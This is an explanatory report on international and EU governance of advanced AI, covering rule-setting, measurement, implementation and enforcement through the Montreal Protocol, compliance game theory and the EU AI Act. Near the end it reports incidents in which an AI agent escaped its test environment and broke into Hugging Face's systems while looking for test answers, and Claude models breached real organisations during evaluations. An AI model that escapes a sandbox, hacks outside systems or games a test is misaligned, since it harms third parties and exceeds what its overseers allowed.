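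Delay also requires somebody with the power to enforce it. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that within a few decades, small local choices add up to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war, and would amount to a world government. People would get used to a static world and come to think it proper. If ending the delay required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, and the delay might last forever.

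Ord had tried to avoid this. He warned that world government could lead to global totalitarianism, and wanted only the bare minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from ruining everyone's future. Hanson's argument still damages the case for the long reflection, because such minimal rules could not halt the ordinary changes he describes. The argument is much weaker against a one-month pause in one industry, since Hanson allows that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time may be possible.

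Even a short-lived rule can outlast its purpose. MacAskill notes that liberal values in the American Constitution have survived for over 250 years, in modified form, and could spread further if the United States wins the race to superintelligence. In *How to make the future better*, he proposes making new institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless somebody reauthorises them. His model is Intelsat, the American-led body that built the first global communications satellite network under interim agreements. A reauthorisation clause puts the burden on those who want an institution to continue, but it gives less protection if they have gained control of the vote in the meantime.

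### A test for proposals

A proposal can promise to keep options open and still favour one destination. Four questions help to expose this:

- Would people with opposed end goals each accept the proposal for their own reasons?
- Would its supporters still accept it if their rivals held the powers it creates?
- Does it lapse unless people renew it, or continue unless people stop it?
- If it proves to be a mistake, can the people it binds reverse it?

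A one-month pause does well because it ends automatically and leaves nearly everything as it was, though it would be a real sacrifice for anyone who was about to win or who needs a cure soon. MacAskill's convention does less well on the question about rivals, since few Americans would accept the same plan if Beijing were drafting it.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) is a harder case. It considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government, and argues that this makes an interim project run by a coalition of democracies more desirable. Outsiders would receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. The time limit and the protection against one-man rule both serve intermediate outcomes. Limiting membership to democracies is partly a practical judgement, since in a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people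 thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, against 31 per cent in the likely member countries. But it also gives one political system control over the choice of what follows, and a committed Chinese communist would see that as an end goal. The coalition's voting weights also need scrutiny. The note proposes fixing them so that no country could gain power by multiplying its population, but concedes that fixed weights could become very disproportionate.

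A permanent, equal division of the future between the United States and China would suit both governments if they feared losing, but it would leave out the rest of the world. In Moorhouse's model, other countries lose nothing, because the winner would have taken everything anyway. But if a wider settlement was possible later, those countries would lose their place in it. A deal that covered a tenth of future resources and expired after 20 years would give each power less insurance, but it would let people who know more settle the rest later.

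## The four functions: setting rules, measurement, implementation and enforcement

An agreement, whether a one-month pause or a twenty-year bargain, works only if people perform the four functions of governance: setting rules, measurement, implementation and enforcement. Setting rules means deciding what the agreement forbids. Measurement means finding out whether the parties are complying. Implementation means turning the agreement into working practice, and enforcement means making sure that a party that breaks it ends up worse off than if it had complied. A body may perform several of these functions or share one with other bodies.

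| Function | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting rules** | Evidence of a problem, the interests of those affected, a way of deciding | A statement of what actors must, may or should do | The rule is too weak or too vague, or it controls the wrong thing |
| **Measurement** | Reports, inspections, instruments, tests | Findings about what systems can do and what actors are doing | Actors report falsely or not at all, or nobody looks in the right place |
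| **Implementation** | A rule, with laws, staff, money and technology to carry it out | Changed conduct in factories, offices and laboratories | The law exists on paper, but nobody has the means to apply it |
| **Enforcement** | Findings of a breach and the power to respond | Consequences that make compliance pay | The penalty is too small or too unlikely, or it hurts the punisher too much to be believable |

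The agreement on the ozone layer is a good example because it has been in place long enough to run into problems and recover from them. Ozone in the upper atmosphere shields living things from ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, destroy it. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which every state has ratified, phases out these gases.

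### Setting rules

Setting rules means deciding what actors must, may or should do. Governments began with almost no rules on ozone. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, they promised only to cooperate on research, exchange information and harmonise their policies. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) recounts that scientists then agreed more firmly that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which would have halved CFC consumption from its 1986 level by 2000. In June 1990 they decided to end consumption entirely by 2000.

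Later adjustments brought the deadline forward. Developed countries had to cut their consumption of the main CFCs to a quarter of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, except for uses that the parties agree are essential. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person had until 2010, ten years longer than the 1990 timetable allowed.

The protocol defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. Officials can count these quantities at factories and ports, but they could not measure the leaks from millions of old refrigerators. The protocol weights each gas by how much ozone it destroys, with a weight of 1 for CFC-11 and 10 for halon-1301, a gas found in fire extinguishers.

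The protocol addresses two problems that many agreements face. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to cut back while most of its competitors stayed out. The parties can also tighten the schedule without a new treaty. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years, and the parties then seek consensus on any change. If they can't reach it, they can adopt the change with two-thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developing countries and the rest. The change then binds even the states that voted against it.

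Rules can fail even when everybody obeys them. Chayes and Chayes cite the international whaling convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed. Rules can also fail because they are vague. The 1972 treaty on missile defence required the United States and the Soviet Union to put early-warning radars along the edge of their territory, but did not define how wide the edge was. The Soviet Union built some up to 400 kilometres from the border, and the Americans did not react. Some observers thought the lack of reaction encouraged the Soviet Union to build the next one about 700 kilometres inside the border, at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia.

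### Measurement

Measurement means finding out what systems can do and what actors are doing, including whether they comply with the rules. A developer who tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon is doing measurement, and so is a chemist who estimates how much ozone a gas destroys.

Measurement under the ozone treaty starts with self-reporting. Each government must send the treaty's secretariat its figures for production, imports and exports within nine months of the end of the year. Four years after the treaty was signed, only about half of its members had fully reported their CFC consumption. A group of experts concluded that most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the data.

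Even a complete set of reports contains only what governments choose to include. Verification is measurement that lets one party confirm another's compliance without relying on its word. This is possible for CFCs because the gases last for decades and spread around the world. Scientists can sample the air at remote stations and compare the concentration with what should remain after natural breakdown. If the concentration falls more slowly than expected, someone is still emitting CFCs.

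### Implementation

Implementation puts a rule into practice through laws, staff, money, procedures and technical controls. The ozone treaty binds states, but most CFCs came from factories, so each government needs its own system to control them. Since 2000, for example, the treaty has required parties to license imports and exports of the controlled gases.

Chayes and Chayes point out that even rich governments struggle with this part. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, even though both countries had export controls and good reason to apply them. Poorer governments often lack the scientists, officials and money to build such a system.

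The protocol addresses this through the Multilateral Fund, which developed countries pay into. The fund covers developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra they have to spend because of the treaty. If a refrigerator factory needs a new production line anyway, and a conventional one costs $10 million while an ozone-safe one costs $12 million, the incremental cost is $2 million. According to Chayes and Chayes, this was the first treaty whose parties promised significant help with such costs.

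Developing countries made sure the text recognises that their ability to comply will depend on receiving the promised money and technology. A country that cannot meet its obligations because the help has not arrived can notify the secretariat, and the other countries may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider its case.

### Enforcement

Enforcement attaches consequences to a breach so that parties are better off complying. Under the ozone treaty, enforcement against its own members is gentle. The *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), allows another party, the secretariat or the country concerned to raise a case. The case goes to an Implementation Committee of ten elected parties, which normally meets twice a year and seeks an "amicable solution". The committee may gather information inside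 a country only at that country's invitation. It then makes recommendations to the full meeting of the parties, which decides what to do.

UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* has three entries: assistance, cautions, and suspension of specific rights under the treaty, such as the right to trade or to receive money from the fund. It includes no fines. Many cases never come close to suspension. UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* records that in 2025 Israel reported itself for consuming 4.33 weighted tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which had been used as substitutes for CFCs, against a limit of 1.6. The committee noted Israel's explanation and its work on a plan to return to compliance.

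The treaty is harsher on non-members. Its parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs from them starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer countries to trade with. A non-member could escape the bans by showing that it fully complied with the controls, so the bans were aimed at free riders rather than at all non-members. Any party may leave on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years, but it would then face the bans itself.

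### The CFC-11 emissions

CFC-11 is the second most abundant ozone-depleting gas that the protocol controls, and its production should have stopped worldwide by 2010. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, reported that emissions had been rising since 2012. The most likely explanation was unreported new production.

Tracing the source took another year. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, written by members of the research team for Dialogue Earth, describes eastern China as the main cause of the rise. Science News puts its share at about half. Researchers combine frequent air samples with a computer model of how the atmosphere moves to work out which places the air in a polluted sample has passed over. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, used this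 method to track the region's later emissions, with measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan.

Journalists and campaigners had meanwhile found that manufacturers in China were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. According to idw, a German science news service, China told treaty meetings in 2018 and 2019 that its inspectors had found some banned substances, but in far smaller amounts than the air samples implied. China also reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production plants.

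Emissions then fell quickly. NOAA (2021) reported that the drop between 2018 and 2019 was about as large as the rise between 2012 and 2017, and that the world had avoided a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery. By 2019 global emissions were back at their average for 2008 to 2012. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall.

Emissions began to fall at about the time the scientists went public, which is strong evidence that detection led to the decline. "We raised a red flag," Montzka told reporters, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. The treaty's own bodies played only a small part. Its reporting system had missed the production, and its committee could have investigated in China only by invitation. Independent scientists found the breach, and the Chinese government punished the producers. The treaty provided the rule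 that made the emissions a scandal and the meetings at which China had to explain them.

The source of roughly half of the excess emissions is still unknown, partly because the monitoring stations cover only some regions. The parties have since begun to extend the network. It is also unclear why Chinese inspectors found so little. They may have missed plants, or producers may have shut the plants down before the inspectors arrived.

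Verification was unusually easy for CFCs because a hidden factory's emissions can be detected in air that anyone can sample. Secretly training an AI model leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to find the computers, persuade an insider to talk, or rely on the developer's records.

### Choosing a rule that people can check

Changing one function can often fix a weakness in another. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) discusses an example from the political scientist Ronald Mitchell. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea. Hardly anyone monitored them, and discharges ranged from three to more than thirty times the legal limit.

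In 1978 governments switched to an equipment rule, which required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water so that it would no longer mix with oil and then be discharged into the sea. Inspectors in port can check whether a ship has the tanks and the certificate to prove it, and the port can detain a ship that doesn't. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine. Although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, compliance became almost perfect.

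The change of rule made violations easier to detect, and officials could impose a penalty on the spot when a ship visited port. But equipment is only a proxy for the oil in the water, so a rule about equipment protects the sea only as long as having the equipment means discharging less oil. AI regulators face the same choice whenever they regulate something countable, such as the amount of computing power used for training, instead of the danger itself.

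### How large a penalty has to be

Economists usually treat cheating as a gamble, as Heyes (1998) explains in a review of environmental enforcement. Scholz (1997) traces the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Let *G* be what an actor gains from a breach, *q* the probability that somebody detects it, and *F* the penalty that follows. For a one-off decision, compliance pays when

*q* × *F* ≥ *G*.

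In the table of two developers, a developer that rushes while its rival is cautious gains 2. If a regulator catches every breach, a penalty of 2 is just enough to cancel that gain. If it catches only one breach in four, the penalty must be 8, and if it catches one in a hundred, the penalty must be 200.

The condition assumes that the actor knows the odds, cares only about the average result and keeps the gain even when caught. It also assumes that a penalty always follows detection. If officials act on only half of the breaches they find, the penalty must double again. Penalties also cannot rise without limit to make up for poor detection. A fine of 200 deters a company that could pay at most 20 before going bankrupt no more than a fine of 20 would, so a regulator that relies on fines must catch at least one breach in ten.

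Between states there is often nobody to impose a fine, but each can stop cooperating. The repeated version of the developers' game shows when this threat is enough. It needs five symbols:

- *T* is the payoff in one round from breaking the agreement while the other side keeps it (5 in the table).
- *R* is the payoff to each when both keep it (3).
- *P* is the payoff to each when neither does (1).
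- *q* is now the probability that the other side detects a breach before the next round.
- *δ*, the discount factor, is what one unit in the next round is worth today. It lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for actors who are impatient or who doubt that there will be a next round.

Suppose that once either side detects a breach, both stop cooperating for good. A cheat gains *T* − *R* at once. With probability *q*, it then loses *R* − *P* in every later round. A loss of one unit in each of those rounds is worth *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ and so on, which adds up to *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

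*T* − *R* ≤ *q*(*R* − *P*) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which is the same as

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / ((*T* − *R*) + *q*(*R* − *P*)).

With the developers' payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/(2 + 2*q*). The last column below converts the discount factor into the highest rate per round, much like an interest rate, at which the actors can discount the future and still cooperate.

| Chance of detection per round (*q*) | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation | Highest discount rate |
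|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 10% |

Slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain, as unlikely detection does, because each round lasts until the other side can respond. The rise in CFC-11 emissions was announced about six years after it began. An actor with a discount factor of 0.9 per year has a discount factor of about 0.53 over six years, which is barely enough to sustain cooperation even if detection is certain.

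The model leaves out false alarms, though a mistaken accusation would permanently end an agreement that both sides were keeping. It also assumes that neither side can detect a breach from its own results. That assumption fits slow, widespread harm such as ozone loss better than it fits a product race, in which a cautious developer would soon notice its rival's release. The victim of a breach also loses 2 units in every round of permanent retaliation, so it may prefer to forgive, and a rival that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply.

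The assumption that matters most for AI is that the game continues. If a single breach can be decisive, there is no later round in which to punish it, so the discount factor falls towards zero and even perfect detection cannot sustain the agreement.

### Help or penalties

The formulas assume that states break agreements because they gain from doing so. Abram Chayes, a law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, doubted that this explains many breaches. They argued that states sign only treaties that suit them, and that long negotiations shape what governments see as their interests. Once a treaty is in force, officials regard it as binding and find it easier to follow the rule than to weigh its advantages and disadvantages each time.

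When states fail to comply, Chayes and Chayes usually blame vague wording, lack of capacity, or changes that take longer than the timetable allows. The remedies are clearer rules, money and technical help, and persuasion. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. A treaty also does not need perfect compliance. Drivers on American interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit, and most police forces tolerate this. Similarly, the missile defence treaty stayed in force despite the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet Union eventually admitted was a breach and agreed to remove.

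Chayes and Chayes say they are assuming that states generally tend to comply, and they accept that nobody can prove this by counting. For example, Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia for years but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and no sensible statistic can weigh those years of compliance against the two invasions.

Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply with treaties but think this proves little. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by three-quarters. She hears about as few mistakes at their concerts as at those in a district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments may likewise comply so well because they avoid treaties that would be hard to keep. A treaty's depth is what matters, meaning how far it makes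 states depart from what they would have done without it.

In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. As the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Deeper agreements therefore need stronger punishment, and no available punishment can sustain the deepest ones.

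The naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington after the First World War supports this view. It was ambitious, and the parties cheated. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons each, against a maximum of 33,000. Vague wording does not explain these breaches, and neither does lack of capacity, since bigger ships take more capacity to build. Arms control at the end of the Cold War fits less well. One treaty cut strategic nuclear warheads by 40 per cent with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of the Soviet system had changed what its government would have done even without the treaty. That may be right, but it also shows that depth is hard to measure, because we have to guess what states would have done without the treaty.

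They regarded the Montreal Protocol itself as shallow. Most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before its ratification, and studies they cite suggest that polluters were already prepared to make them. This describes the first years better than the later ones. Some producers evidently still found CFC-11 worth making after 2010, so by then complying with the ban meant giving up something that at least some of them wanted. Russia also failed to meet its commitments. Tallberg (2002) reports in *Paths to Compliance* that the treaty's problem-solving methods dealt with most violations, but that persistent ones such as Russia's ended only when associated institutions threatened penalties.

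Tallberg concludes that help and penalties work best together. His main evidence is the European Union, which first gives governments money, extra time and guidance on what the rules mean, then monitors them, takes them to court, and imposes sanctions only as a last step. Until the early 1990s it could not impose sanctions, and governments ignored a growing number of court judgments. Once the court could impose penalties, they began to comply. One of the cases they settled arose from a fifteen-year-old complaint against France.

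A penalty also has to do more than compensate the victim, because otherwise a violator may accept it and keep breaking the rule. The World Trade Organization lets a wronged country withdraw trade concessions of equal value. When the European Union faced this retaliation over its ban on hormone-treated beef, it accepted the retaliation and kept the ban.

The CFC-11 case partly supports both sides. Publicity and diplomacy seem to have been enough to persuade the Chinese government to act, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. The government then used arrests and demolition against the producers. A treaty that aims to change what companies do may need persuasion to influence governments and force to influence the companies.

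For AI, the right mix of help and penalties depends on who might break the rule. Governments without engineers or inspectors need help more than penalties. Leading developers and great powers have the staff and money to comply, but may gain a great deal by breaking the rule. The argument of Downs and colleagues applies more strongly to them, and an agreement that relied on help and goodwill would probably have to be shallow.

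### Other lists of functions

Scholars and officials have divided up governance in other ways. In 2009 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal split regulation into five stages: agenda-setting, negotiation, implementation, monitoring and enforcement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions and proposes four kinds of institution to perform them. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. The United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI named seven functions in its interim report of December 2023.

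| | Setting rules | Measurement | Implementation | Enforcement | No clear place among the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abbott and Snidal** | Agenda-setting; negotiation | Monitoring | Implementation | Enforcement | None |
| **Ho and colleagues** | Safety norms and standards | Monitoring compliance | Support for applying standards; control of inputs | None by name | Safety research; consensus on opportunities and risks; building frontier AI; access to AI |
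| **Maas and Villalobos** | Political consensus and norms; coordination of policy | No separate model | No separate model | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Scientific consensus; emergency response; joint research; sharing benefits or access |
| **UN advisory body** | Compatible national rules; standards and risk frameworks | Monitoring risks and incidents | No separate function | Compliance and accountability | Scientific assessment; emergency response; AI for economic and social benefit; sharing talent, computing power and data |

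Abbott and Snidal's stages fit the four functions easily, since their first two are both parts of setting rules. Separating those two is useful when the main obstacle is getting an issue discussed at all. Otherwise the distinction matters little, because neither stage produces a rule without the other.

Ho and colleagues call one of their two groups of functions "International Rulemaking and Enforcement", but none of the four functions in that group is to impose penalties. The nearest is controlling inputs, such as chips, data and the models themselves. This can be implementation, if a licence is simply how a rule works in practice, or enforcement, if suppliers cut off a country that has broken the rule. The trade bans in the ozone treaty can also be either.

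Building scientific consensus fits the four functions only partly. Finding out how dangerous a technology is counts as measurement, but getting experts from rival countries to agree on the answer is a separate task that comes before any rule. The ozone negotiations progressed once scientists agreed about CFCs. Agreement about AI may be harder to reach. Maas and Villalobos report the objection that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the usual model for a body that builds scientific consensus, came after almost two decades of international scientific assessments. Researchers who study digital technology also often cannot get the data they need, because companies hold it.

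Sharing benefits can be an aim of governance rather than one of its functions, but it can also support those functions. The Multilateral Fund paid for implementation, and the possibility of losing its money gave members a reason to comply. Ho and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that access to advanced AI could persuade countries to join a system of rules. That would work only if members could withhold access from countries that broke the rules, which is in tension with the aim of helping the countries that have the least. Joint research can also support the functions. Better tests for dangerous capabilities would improve measurement, and better safeguards would make a strict rule easier to follow, but a laboratory does not govern anyone merely by building frontier AI.

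Emergency response is the clearest omission from the four functions. If an AI system disables hospitals in several countries, somebody has to warn other countries, restore the machines and contain the damage, whether or not anyone broke a rule. The UN advisory body grouped this work with monitoring risks and reporting incidents, which makes sense for the warnings but not for the recovery. Governments can use the four functions to prepare for recovery by agreeing who must help, testing whether they could, paying for equipment and penalising those who fail to help. But the response itself begins after governance has failed to prevent the harm, and a governance system could perform all four functions well and still have nobody ready to respond.

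## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers all four functions in a single statute. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in all 27 member states, including to foreign companies that sell AI there. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most other regulators had produced. The AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI.

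### Rules for uses and rules for models

Most of the Act sorts AI by what people use it for. It bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation and scoring people in ways that threaten their rights. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must manage risks, meet quality criteria for data and keep technical documentation. These systems include AI for sensitive uses in areas such as education, biometrics and migration, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. For chatbots and deepfakes, companies mainly have to disclose the use of AI, by telling users when they are dealing with a machine, labeling deepfakes and putting machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The Act places almost no duties on other uses, such as spam filters.

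Sorting by use doesn't work for a model that can both tutor a child and write malware. The Act therefore places separate duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Commission guidelines classify a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

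Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which is roughly a danger that comes with the most powerful capabilities and could have a significant effect across the EU market. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as additions. This count is only a proxy for danger, but a company can work it out before training ends. A provider may contest the presumption by arguing that its model is exceptionally safe for its size, and the European Commission may designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if it considers the model just as capable. The Commission can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

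Under Article 55, providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. These duties are very general, and the Act doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how low a risk must be.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies some of the missing detail. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of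 meeting them.

Technical standards carry more legal weight than the code. If a company follows a harmonised European standard, the law presumes that it complies with the duties the standard covers. Signing the code creates no such presumption, but companies may rely on the code as evidence of compliance, and the Commission must take their commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

### Who measures

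Developers do most of the measurement themselves. They evaluate their own models, write the documentation and report incidents to the AI Office. The Office can then request documents and access to a model, and can run its own evaluation, with or without independent experts. A scientific panel of 60 outside experts can also send the Commission a formal alert about a model.

High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the system meets the requirements. For most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Only biometric systems on that list may need a notified body, an outside organisation that governments authorise to assess products. AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's usual assessment, which may involve an outside organisation. A provider may conclude that its system isn't high-risk even though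 it belongs to a listed area, but the provider must document its reasoning and register the system in a public database.

The Act produces much more reporting than verification. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Such checks would catch false reports, but an honest evaluation can still miss a dangerous capability.

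According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), people who work with model providers can report breaches to the AI Office anonymously. Companies that build on someone else's model have their own channel for complaints about its developer. The general complaint tool is not anonymous and does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, so a member of the public cannot use it to report a suspicion that a developer skipped its safety tests.

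### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The EU therefore changed the dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. According to its preamble, the delays in preparing the standards and national authorities made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

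The delays made each other worse for some manufacturers. Certain product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body, if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product includes AI, the manufacturer may do this only if standards or official specifications also cover all of the AI requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, and the framework for authorising those bodies was also late.

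| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation, social scoring and similar practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
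| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as education and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, everything in the table applies except the two sets of high-risk rules. As a further exception, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains.

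The new bans cover apps built to undress people in photographs. They also cover a general image generator if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Before these bans existed, the Commission had to use the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It opened a formal investigation into X under that act in January 2026 over sexual images made with X's Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

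The Omnibus also loosened some rules. Companies now only have to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. Most requirements for AI in machinery will move into the machinery law. Small and medium-sized companies get simpler paperwork, and some of this relief now extends to slightly larger ones.

The Act gives companies a reason to start selling high-risk systems before its rules for them take effect. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit by then can keep selling identical units without certification until it significantly changes the design. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 therefore avoids duties it would face if it waited until December. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

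In other respects the Omnibus strengthened supervision. The AI Office is now the only supervisor for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. To supervise these systems, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on companies that refuse to cooperate.

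The office has few staff for this work. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports 71 staff in the two units that handle compliance and the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Under the Omnibus, the office is to receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount will be decided in later negotiations. The Commission has also warned that enforcement will depend on governments properly designating and funding their national authorities.

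### Enforcement since August 2026

Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models, the limit is €15 million or 3 per cent. Under Article 99, companies that give authorities misleading information about an AI system face up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent. Small companies that sell AI systems pay at most the lower of the two figures in each case.

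The European Commission gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and issue fines. It calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and says that the AI Office may use the stronger powers when discussions are not enough.

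The first formal requests for information, which model providers must answer under *Article 91*, went out within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal discussions. Mätzler notes that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests.

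Two incidents that became public in July 2026 put the Act to a harder test. An AI agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to the test. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, because a mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. By late November, according to Uuk, the Commission had asked them for more details, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. Those questions suggest that the companies' own reports had been incomplete.

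By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine or finding of a breach under the rules for general-purpose models. The known steps in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases are requests for information, which come before any formal proceedings.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents at all. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On that reading, an unreleased model that attacks a hospital's network during a test could fall outside the rules. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it. Once a company has released a model, the Commission could argue that this duty extends to what happened in the laboratory. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

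Large penalties would also have political consequences. When the EU said it would fine Google €890 million under a separate competition law for digital markets, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants early and active enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

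### One model from threshold to fine

Northlight, an imaginary American company, plans to train a general-purpose model on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^23 per day, so training passes 10^25 operations after 29 days. A 60-day run will use about 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

1. **Notification.** Under *Article 52*, Northlight has two weeks from the moment it knows that the run will cross the threshold. It therefore cannot wait for day 29 if it has already decided on 60 days.
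2. **Classification.** Northlight argues that its model is too weak at biology and hacking to pose systemic risks. The Commission finds the evidence thin, rejects the argument and puts the model on its public list.
3. **Testing.** Northlight signs the Code of Practice and tests the model, which turns out to be good at breaking into company networks. It adds safeguards and releases the model in Europe.
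4. **Detection.** An employee tells the AI Office anonymously that Northlight left its worst test results out of the documentation. Discussions with the company settle nothing.
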